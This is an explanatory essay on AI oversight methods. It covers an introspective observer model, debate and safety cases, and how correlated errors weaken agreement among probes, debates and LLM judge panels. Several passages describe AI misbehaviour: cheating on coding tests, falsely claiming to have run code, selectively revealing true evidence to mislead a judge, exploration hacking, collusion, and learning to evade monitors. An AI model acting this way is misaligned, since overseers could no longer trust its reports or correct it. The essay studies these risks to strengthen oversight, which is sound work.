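*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) instead trains a model to answer questions about itself in a separate role, the observer. The observer shares the assistant's weights and continues from the same conversation, so it has access to the computation behind the assistant's reply without translating saved activations. The assistant never sees the questions or the observer's answers.

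The researchers trained the observer on Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. They first finetuned it to predict what the assistant would do and to explain replies influenced by a hidden instruction, such as "talk like a pirate". They then used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. In one exercise, the observer estimated how likely the assistant was to show some behaviour if the prompt were edited, and was rewarded according to how close its estimate was to the frequency in actual samples. Throughout, additional training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

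They tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that had not appeared in its training:

- adopting a user's ethical judgment under pressure
- giving a different answer to a science question when the context sounds dangerous
- cheating on coding tests
- falsely claiming to have run code or to be human
- letting unrelated values influence a numerical estimate

The table gives the mean AUROC when each method answered without reasoning first.

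| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant answering about itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, finetuned on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, finetuned on the observer's data | 0.647 |

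The last two rows test whether sharing the assistant's weights matters. Both models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and learned from the same data, but did much worse. They also did much worse than the transcript reader, which had no such training, so some of their deficit may come from the models themselves or from the finetuning. The comparison therefore probably overstates the value of shared weights.

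The observer's advantage also depended on how it answered. When every method reasoned and then stated a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and the transcript monitor GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that a stated probability is too coarse a measure. But a debate judge would usually receive a stated answer, so this near-tie is more relevant to debate than the comparison that favored the observer.

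Training the observer also made direct questioning of the assistant more accurate, raising its AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892, almost equal to the observer's 0.899 on the changed assistant. The cause is unclear. If the effect carried over to debate, it could make cross-examination more informative even if the judge saw no readings.

The evaluations covered one model and yes-or-no questions. The cheating test had only 40 examples, and none of the tests involved a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. The researchers didn't measure the accuracy of the observer's free-form explanations. Bob could therefore cite some evidence for trusting its estimate of the probability that Alice was lying, but not for trusting its account of why.

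The researchers also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. This conflicts with Hubinger's design, in which a model wins the debate by exposing its opponent's reasoning and is rewarded in training for winning. Hubinger argued that checks probably have to be part of training, because a model that has already become deceptive may be able to fool the tools. Both arguments are plausible, and which danger is greater is still an open question. A team could start by using readings only in debates whose outcomes don't feed into training.

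### True readings that mislead

Even with accurate tools, a debater can choose which readings the judge sees. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, but the judge forms a belief about the cause, which the debate never examined.

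They prove a version of this for a protocol in which a debater estimates the probability of each step in a long computation. The opponent can challenge any estimate, and the judge then checks that one step. Suppose the debater shifts every estimate slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact that it wants to reveal. If the shift Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to small changes, an honest opponent will rarely object. The debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation returns "yes". Meanwhile, the information revealed over T steps grows at least in proportion to

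Δ² × T

until it reaches a fixed share of everything there is to know about the hidden fact. With d = 150, the largest shift covered by this guarantee is about 0.04 percentage points, so the product reaches 1 after roughly 5.8 million steps. Short debates would reveal very little this way, but a debate about a million-line program could involve far longer computations.

As a partial remedy, the opponent can challenge the average error over a window of W steps. A debater that adds a persistent shift of at least 1/(d√W) then wins less than 1% of the time, while one that adds no shift still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch shifts that the original guarantee allowed. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more to check.

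The theorems are narrower than the bridge example because they measure how much the transcript reveals about a hidden fact, and what it reveals may be true. Holland and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could instead measure how far the judge's beliefs move towards a target the debater chooses, but they prove nothing about that case and ran no experiments with language models.

Selective reporting would be easier with internal evidence than with bridges, because a single answer can activate many features. Bob might truthfully report that a feature labelled "concealment" was active while Alice described the program. If the same feature is active in a third of harmless descriptions of security software, the report is little evidence of concealment. Alice could reply by running the tool on such descriptions and showing the judge how often the feature is active.

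There seems to be no published reply to Holland and colleagues, but earlier experiments support part of one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites work on consultancy by Michael and colleagues, including sessions with a human consultant instead of a model. In those sessions, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have brought up. An opponent therefore has a reason to correct any selection that might affect the verdict, but not one that affects some other belief, as in the bridge example, because correcting it wouldn't help the opponent win.

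An experiment could measure how well opponents do this. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a simple setup it could follow, in which a weak judge classifies an image after seeing only 4 of its 36 cells. Agents choose the cells, and every cell is genuine, so they can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. Replacing the cells with features from a language model would test the same thing for internal evidence.

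### What internal evidence could add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre without an outside connection and sends back papers, and the main danger is that it sabotages the research. Buhl, Pfau and two co-authors, all at AISI, rest the case on four claims:

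1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do noticeably better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising past a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

Internal evidence could contribute most to the first claim. The main threat to that claim is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide, and its debates would still look normal. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling this out will require new methods for examining internals. One of their ideas is to look for structure in the model's weights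 that suggests some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward. No such method is reliable yet, which they call a major gap. Researchers would use these methods to examine the training process, and the debate judge would not need to see the results.

The second claim depends on the judge being accurate. In the sketch, a model simulates human judgment during training, and it might deliberately misrepresent that judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Evidence about the judge model's internals could help detect this. It would not address biases in the human judgment being simulated, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest problems.

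The third claim relies on regular retraining, which works only if a few mistakes are tolerable. If a single mistake could be disastrous, the developer would have to show that the model won't behave differently once deployed. Buhl and colleagues suggest that interpretability might help find situations where it would.

The fourth claim depends mostly on the deployment setting, including how many harmful actions sabotage would take and how often the datacentre is reset, so internal evidence adds little. One threat they list under this claim resembles the bridge example, since an agent could include true but subtly misleading statements in its papers. They note that debates about whether a paper contains false claims might miss these, and suggest debating the agent's individual actions as well.

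These contributions would be modest, and the sketch is far from a finished case. Buhl and colleagues say current techniques can't make its argument strong. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates arguments from interpretability as potentially strong but weak to moderate in practice, because the tools may miss dangerous reasoning at a finer level of detail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for neglecting how to manage risks over a system's whole life.

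Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining debate with separate arguments, including ones about model internals, so that the overall case might hold up even if each argument has flaws. This works better if the debate judge hasn't seen the internal evidence. Otherwise, the argument from debate depends partly on the interpretability tools, and a fault in those tools weakens both arguments.

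## How much agreement between methods is worth

A debate verdict, a probe score and a trained student's answer may all indicate that a program is safe. Buhl and colleagues suggested that a safety case could survive flaws in its separate arguments. Whether it could depends on how often the arguments fail together, because three checks that pass the same false answers offer little more protection than one.

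### The consistency argument

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike presents many alignment techniques as tests of whether a model's claims are consistent with something else:

- **Task decomposition:** the model's work on a whole task should match what it gets by doing the parts separately and putting them together.
- **Recursive reward modelling:** its behaviour should match its own critiques and explanations.
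- **Cross-examination:** its answers should match when people ask the same question in different ways.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** its claims should match those of copies trained on human labels.
- **Interpretability:** its claims should match what researchers understand about its internals.
- **Logic and probability:** its statements should obey the axioms of both.
- **Interpretation of instructions:** its behaviour should match its own reading of broad directives.

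According to Leike, a model that passed many such checks would either tell the truth or be "an incredibly consistent liar". He doesn't claim that such a liar is impossible. His argument is that consistent lying takes skill, and that developers can demand more skill than their models have. It needs three premises:

1. A false answer that passes the checks is a deliberate lie, which the model has to keep consistent.
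2. Each added check raises the capability needed to do this.
3. Developers can find enough checks to raise the requirement above the capability of their best models.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. An extra check can't make lying easier, but it may not make it any harder if one skill is enough to pass several checks. Suppose a model invents a story about why a suspicious function never runs. Cross-examination could expose it, because separate copies would have to invent the same story without communicating. Copies of a human simulator would agree without coordinating, because they all predict what the same evaluator would believe. The same skill lets a human simulator match copies trained on human labels, since the labels also record what people believe. Against this kind of model, adding the weak-to-strong check to cross-examination barely makes lying harder. A probe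 could help more, provided the model represents the truth separately from the evaluator's opinion and the probe has found the representation of the truth.

The first premise leaves out honest mistakes. A model that wrongly believes the function never runs needs no special skill to stay consistent, and even a perfect probe would pass its answer. So passing every check shows at most that a model reports what it believes.

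As for the third premise, nobody has measured how much capability a check requires. Leike made what he called an educated guess that the models he had in mind would have less than about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. He gave no comparable number for the checks, so a team can't use the argument to work out how many checks would be enough.

### Three checks under Bayes' rule

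Bayes' rule applies to false answers of any origin, whether the model is lying or mistaken. When several checks accept an answer, the odds that it is true change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(all accept | true) / P(all accept | false)

A check's likelihood ratio is the probability that it accepts a true answer divided by the probability that it accepts a false one. Suppose each check accepts a true answer with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. The ratio for one check is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If an answer was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the odds that it is true are 9 to 1 after the check accepts it.

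If three checks are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(all accept | true) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

P(all accept | false) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The ratio is 0.729 / 0.001 = 729.

This multiplication only requires the checks' outputs to be independent given the true answer. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) gives the example of two instruments that measure the same quantity with small, independent errors. Their readings are highly dependent because they nearly always lie close together, but once the true value is known, one reading carries no information about the other. Good checks should agree most of the time for the same reason, so frequent agreement isn't a sign of a problem. There is a problem if they accept the same false answers more often than their separate error rates predict.

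Now suppose that a common cause makes all three checks accept a false answer with probability 0.05. For example, all three might track expert opinion, and the experts might be wrong. Each check still accepts 10% of false answers in total, so a team that tested the checks one at a time would notice no difference. Let e be the probability that a check accepts a false answer when the common cause is absent. Then

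0.05 + 0.95 × e = 0.10

e = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

If the checks are otherwise independent, the probability that all three accept a false answer is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ = 0.05 + 0.00014 = 0.05014

and the likelihood ratio is

0.729 / 0.05014 = 14.5

The table applies these numbers to 1,000 answers, of which 850 are right.

| Checks that must all accept | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
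|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 150 | 15% |
| One | 765 | 15 | 1.9% |
| Three, independent | 620 | 0.15 | 0.02% |
| Three, with the common cause | 620 | 7.5 | 1.2% |

With the common cause, the second and third checks remove half of the wrong answers that the first let through, but they also reject another 145 right answers. A team that assumed independence would believe it had one wrong answer in about 4,000, when it really had one in 83.

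Even a rare common cause makes unanimous acceptance much weaker evidence. At a probability of 0.01, the ratio falls from 729 to 68. At 0.001, the cause affects only one false answer in a thousand, but the ratio still falls to 370, about half its original value.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. With the common cause at 0.05, two checks give a ratio of 15.4, slightly better than three, and eight give 8.6, lower than a single check. The ratio falls because each new check rejects more true answers, while the chance of accepting a false answer can't drop below 0.05. The decline would be slower if the checks tended to reject the same true answers, but the ratio could never exceed 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.

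Disagreement keeps nearly all of its value when the checks share a common cause of error. If the three checks are independent, at least one rejects a false answer with probability 0.999 and a true one with probability 0.271, a ratio of 3.7 in favor of the answer being false. With the common cause, the ratio is 3.5. A team that doesn't know whether its checks share a flaw can therefore still treat a rejection as a reason to investigate, but it should be much more cautious about unanimous approval.

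### The effective number of checks

Correlation offers a shorter way to summarize how much a set of checks is worth. As with the averaged weak models, the variance of k checks' average error depends on their shared variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ:

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The average of m independent checks would have variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of checks:

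m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, m equals k, and when ρ = 1, m equals 1. As k grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so any number of checks with a correlation of 0.25 is worth less than four independent ones.

The formula assumes that all pairs of checks are equally correlated. That is a reasonable approximation for similar checks but a doubtful one for a probe, a debate and a student, because two of these might have much more in common with each other than with the third. If the correlations differ, researchers can use their average for ρ, but this hides which checks duplicate each other.

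The effective number also measures the noise in an average, which differs from the evidence in a unanimous verdict. In the common-cause example, any two checks both accept a false answer with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.0526, compared with 0.01 under independence. Their correlation on false answers is

(0.0526 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.47

so the effective number of the three checks is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 1.54. If 1.54 independent checks could exist, their likelihood ratio would be 9 to the power 1.54, or about 29. The actual ratio of 14.5 corresponds to only 1.22 checks.

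Sets of checks with the same correlations can also behave very differently. Suppose three checks each accept 10% of false answers, and any two of them both accept 4%. The correlation is then 1/3 and the effective number is 1.8. If every pair shares the same 4%, requiring all three checks to accept an answer lets through 4% of false answers, and so does a majority vote. If each pair shares a different 4%, with no overlap, any answer that all three accept is true, but a majority vote lets through 12% of false answers. A team has to decide how it will combine its checks before it can say which correlations matter.

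### What panels of model judges are worth

Evaluators often ask several language models to judge the same item and take a majority vote. Three studies from 2026 calculated how many independent judges such panels are worth.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven developers. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so

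9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so Kohli repeated the estimate with a method that doesn't assume equal correlations. This method divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, and it gave the equivalent of 2.16 independent judges. Because of the 1/ρ limit, adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6.

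The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. The nine judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. An average judge in the panel was wrong on about a third of items, so unanimity was useful evidence that an answer was right. It was far weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges with the same accuracy, who would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

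Some of this correlation comes from ambiguous items. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, a judge that agrees with the 40 hasn't made a clear mistake. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item, and these were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets he studied. Because the labels were drawn independently for each item, the human panels lost those four to six votes only because some items were harder than others, and the models lost more than that.

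Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The mean correlation was 0.389 for two judges from different developers and about 0.44 for two from the same developer. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly improved the panel, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

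In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel was five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. They also tested frontier models, including a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The last three rows of the table use the same 400 pairs of responses.

| Panel | Judges | Mean accuracy | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
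|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel, all 1,133 pairs | 10 | not listed | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Open models, one prompt each | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The frontier judges made far fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors coincided. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. If this pattern holds more generally, developers can't expect correlated errors to disappear as their models improve.

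A frontier judge and an open one had a correlation of only 0.07. This suggests that checks of different capability may complement each other, as a strong debater and a weaker judge are supposed to. But the open judges were right on only 66% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so many of their errors were probably close to random, which would also keep the correlation low. Adding these judges raised the effective number to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% compared with 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

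Ignoring the correlations can also change the conclusion of a comparison. Hossain and colleagues simulated panels of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one set of responses. In up to 28% of the panels, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant preference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

A much larger panel brought no improvement. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, assembled 32 models for three tasks of the kind Kohli used. Measured by right and wrong answers, the panel was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. It estimated the distribution of human opinion as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, gave an effective size of 4.2 to 6.5. Because a panel's effective size depends on the measure,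 a team should choose the measure that matches how it will use the answers. The first is the most relevant for deciding whether a single answer is true.

Li and colleagues also improved small panels by replacing at most two members. The replacements were individually weaker but less redundant, and the panels became slightly more accurate as well as more diverse.

All of these judges are language models that read the same text, answer the same question and vote. None of the studies included a probe, a debate or a weak-to-strong student, so their figures can't be assumed to apply to these methods. A probe reads activations instead of text, which might make its errors less similar to a judge's. But Kohli's judges came from seven developers, whereas a probe, a student and a pair of debaters may all depend on the same underlying model. If the three methods had a mean correlation of 0.1, they would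 be worth 2.5 independent checks. At Kohli's 0.391 they would be worth 1.7, and at the 0.56 of the three frontier judges, 1.4.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers dealt with this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Its advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. The method was mostly too expensive outside safety-critical systems. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to try it again now that language models write code cheaply.

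In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a program already tested on several million cases.

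Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Their counts also show what a second program was worth. A randomly chosen program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while both members of a random pair failed on about 13. Under independence, it would have been 0.36. Diversity therefore reduced failures by a factor of more than 50, but joint failures were still about 36 times as common as the theory predicted. (Two programs that fail on the same case may also give different wrong outputs, and a comparison would then reveal the problem.)

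About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. In one, programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Another came from comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which fails at limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed neither fault on the specification. The programmers made the same mistakes separately, probably because those parts of the problem were hard. All the shared faults found in a first analysis involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities gave no protection.

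The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming objected to it, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

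Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) support this view in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, where they review these results together with those of a programming contest with thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second, different program made failures ten to a hundred times rarer. They recommend using diverse components without assuming that they fail independently.

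Bloomfield and colleagues also found that the value of a second component can change over time. They retrained a neural network that detects attacks on a computer network, and its accuracy on about 170,000 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it now got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. If it had been paired with a component that also got those cases wrong, the pair could have become less safe even though the neural network improved. A team that retrains its strong student can't assume that the student still catches the errors the probe misses.

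Very low rates of joint failure are also hard to establish. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that failures are independent at the failure rates life-critical systems require. They also consider the informal arguments for independence too weak for engineers to accept it as an axiom.

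### Whether varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers of science have studied a more general claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis, that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2002 and 2003 that this can fail in a Bayesian model where sources may be reliable or unreliable. An unreliable source in their model is a randomizer that gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whatever the facts.

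Their result is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.2, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it gives a positive report with probability 0.3. One positive report has a likelihood ratio of

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3) = 1.83

Two positive reports from separate sources multiply to 3.36. If both reports come from one source that randomizes each time, the ratio is

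(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3²) / (0.8 × 0.3²) = 3.78

The less varied evidence is stronger because a source that reports at random would seldom give two positive reports in a row. The second report is therefore also evidence that the source is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources usually have a systematic bias. If a biased source gives one positive report, it will give another, so the second report adds nothing. Two reports from one source then have a ratio of only 1.83, compared with 3.36 for separate sources, so the thesis holds again. This model fits probes and trained judges better, because a probe that has learned to track expert opinion will make the same mistake each time it sees the same answer. Claveau did find exceptions when the sources' reliability was only partly independent, but only if each source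 was at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguished two kinds of variety and so found exceptions with much better sources. Evidence can come from sources that are unreliable for different reasons, or it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis. Their numbers can describe a team that suspects a model is lying and reads two features with the same tool. Suppose the initial probability of a lie is 50%, and each feature is active in 33% of lies and 1% of honest answers. The tool works with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives a fixed reading, which is positive a third of the time.

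A positive reading for one feature raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 79%. Reading the same feature again changes nothing, because the tool must give the same result. A positive reading for the other feature then lowers the probability of a lie to 67%, even though the two readings agree. Each feature is absent from most lies, so finding both is unlikely even if the model is lying. A tool stuck on "positive" explains the two readings better, and the probability of that fault rises from an initial 8% to 67%.

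The reversal depends on both readings coming from the same tool. In an example with separate tools, positive readings for two different features raised the probability from 50% to 66% and then to 79%. Using the second tool to reread the first feature instead raised it to 85%. Claveau and Grenier found that sources with fully independent reliability always gave stronger confirmation than sources with fully shared reliability. Testing a second consequence instead of repeating the first gave weaker confirmation in 28% of the possible parameter settings with a shared source, and in 18% with separate sources.

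Partial independence is less predictable. If the sources report on different consequences, making their reliability somewhat more independent can reduce confirmation, even when they are probably reliable. This result comes from numerical searches and has not been proved. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Variety of Evidence* (2020), which defines variety using measures of entropy, defends the thesis in many models but also finds cases where it fails.

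For a team choosing a third check, the safer choice is one that would fail for different reasons than the existing checks, even if it examines the same claim. Applying an existing probe to another sign of dishonesty tests a new consequence, but any fault in the probe could still affect the result.

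## Which causes of failure the three methods share

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for alignment techniques that fail for different reasons. They scored seven techniques against seven failure modes, which they defined as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They concluded that debate and representation engineering would together avoid nearly all seven failure modes. Representation engineering finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then changes the model along those directions.

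### Seven conditions and three methods

The table gives their scores for the three techniques closest to the methods discussed here. "Exposed" means that the technique may fail under the condition.

| Condition | Debate | Weak-to-strong | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | Unclear | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
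| Models become strongly deceptive early in training | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Models collude | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Alignment training generalizes dangerously | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

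Representation engineering avoids five of the seven conditions but not early deception, which debate avoids. It is less certain whether a developer could use both. Dung and Mai note that debate assumes a model acquires its capabilities and alignment in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their capabilities in pretraining.

Dangerous generalization can cause all three methods to fail. For example, a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. Dung and Mai list representation engineering as exposed to this problem in their table and again in their analysis of the technique, where they warn that it may train models to deceive more effectively. In their discussion they describe it as free of the problem, which would mean the three methods share no failure mode, but that sentence is probably a mistake.

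On these scores, weak-to-strong training contributes nothing to the combination. Its one good mark is for cost, and representation engineering has the same mark.

Counting a condition as covered when one method works is also a low standard. Under five of the seven conditions, only one of the three methods still works: debate against early deception, and representation engineering against the other four. A team that wanted several layers of protection would have only one under those conditions. Conditions can also occur together. If a model is deceptive from early on and its copies collude, all three methods fail, because only debate works against early deception and collusion defeats debate. This combination is likely, because two copies of a deceptive model have the same aims.

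The scores are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Debate's mark for deception rests on theorems in which honest strategies win, but a deceptive model could use exploration hacking to keep training from reaching the point where they do. Without this mark, debate would add nothing to representation engineering. Representation engineering's mark for capability also looks generous, because the method has to read the truth about hard questions, and probes trained on lists of two cities did badly on lists of five.

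Unlike representation engineering, a probe used only as a check leaves the model unchanged, so it can neither train the model to deceive better nor correct it. Causes more specific than these seven conditions help explain why a probe, a debate and a student might all approve the same wrong answer.

### The same base model

The student, the debaters and the probe usually depend on the same pretrained model. If that model has a false belief about the million-line program, the student will report it, both debaters will take it for granted, and even a perfect probe will confirm it. A critic or judge built on another company's model might catch the error, but only if different models make different mistakes.

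Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, it starts from the observed agreement c_obs. This is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each chooses at random according to its own probabilities. The measure compares this with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

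c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × u

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and u is the chance that two random wrong options coincide, which is 1/3 when there are four options. The similarity is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If they agree on 80% instead, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would predict.

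Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this. However, the baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. A single tempting wrong option would raise the measured similarity, and so would an error in the answer key, because accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

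*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also finds that models share errors. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

The strongest predictor of shared errors differed between their two datasets. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added about 5.5 points. On the larger one, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, but the same increase in accuracy added only about 1.4. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps, but how much depends on the models.

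More recent evidence comes from other tasks. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of trading agents, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on code written by twelve models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

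*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a mean correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of any such correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, correcting for wrong answers that tempt many models. They had 38 models answer each question in ten sets of benchmarks five times. Their measure considers only cases where at least one of the two models is wrong, whereas CAPA also counts agreement on right answers. They estimated the chance baseline from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question coincided. Pairs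 still shared more errors than expected, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The baseline doesn't account for some questions being harder for every model, so part of the excess probably reflects shared difficulty.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They used a compression program to compare the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts. The program detects shared patterns in the order of characters in two texts. The pairs with the most different patterns had an average excess of 0.086, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the replies showed no such relationship. With capability and meaning held fixed, the rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors was only −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), so the test is a rough guide. A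 team could use it to choose a critic without access to a model's internals. Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups of models chosen this way perform better.

Similarity also affects weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four models of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes had resembled the supervisor's before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this came from differences in accuracy between supervisor and student, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 when those were held fixed.

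| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Everything the weak supervisor or the correctly trained student gets right | 89.2% |

The PGR computed from these averages is 3.3 / 7.1, or 46%. The last row shows that the strong ceiling in the PGR formula isn't a true upper limit, because the weak supervisor got some questions right that the student trained on correct labels got wrong. On those questions, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. It therefore seems to have learned new things from the supervisor, in addition to reporting what it already represented, although ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of these answers.

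Debate-assisted labels may lose some of this benefit, because a supervisor that has read the strong model's arguments probably makes mistakes more like the strong model's. Nobody appears to have measured how similar the supervisor and the strong model are before and after adding debate.

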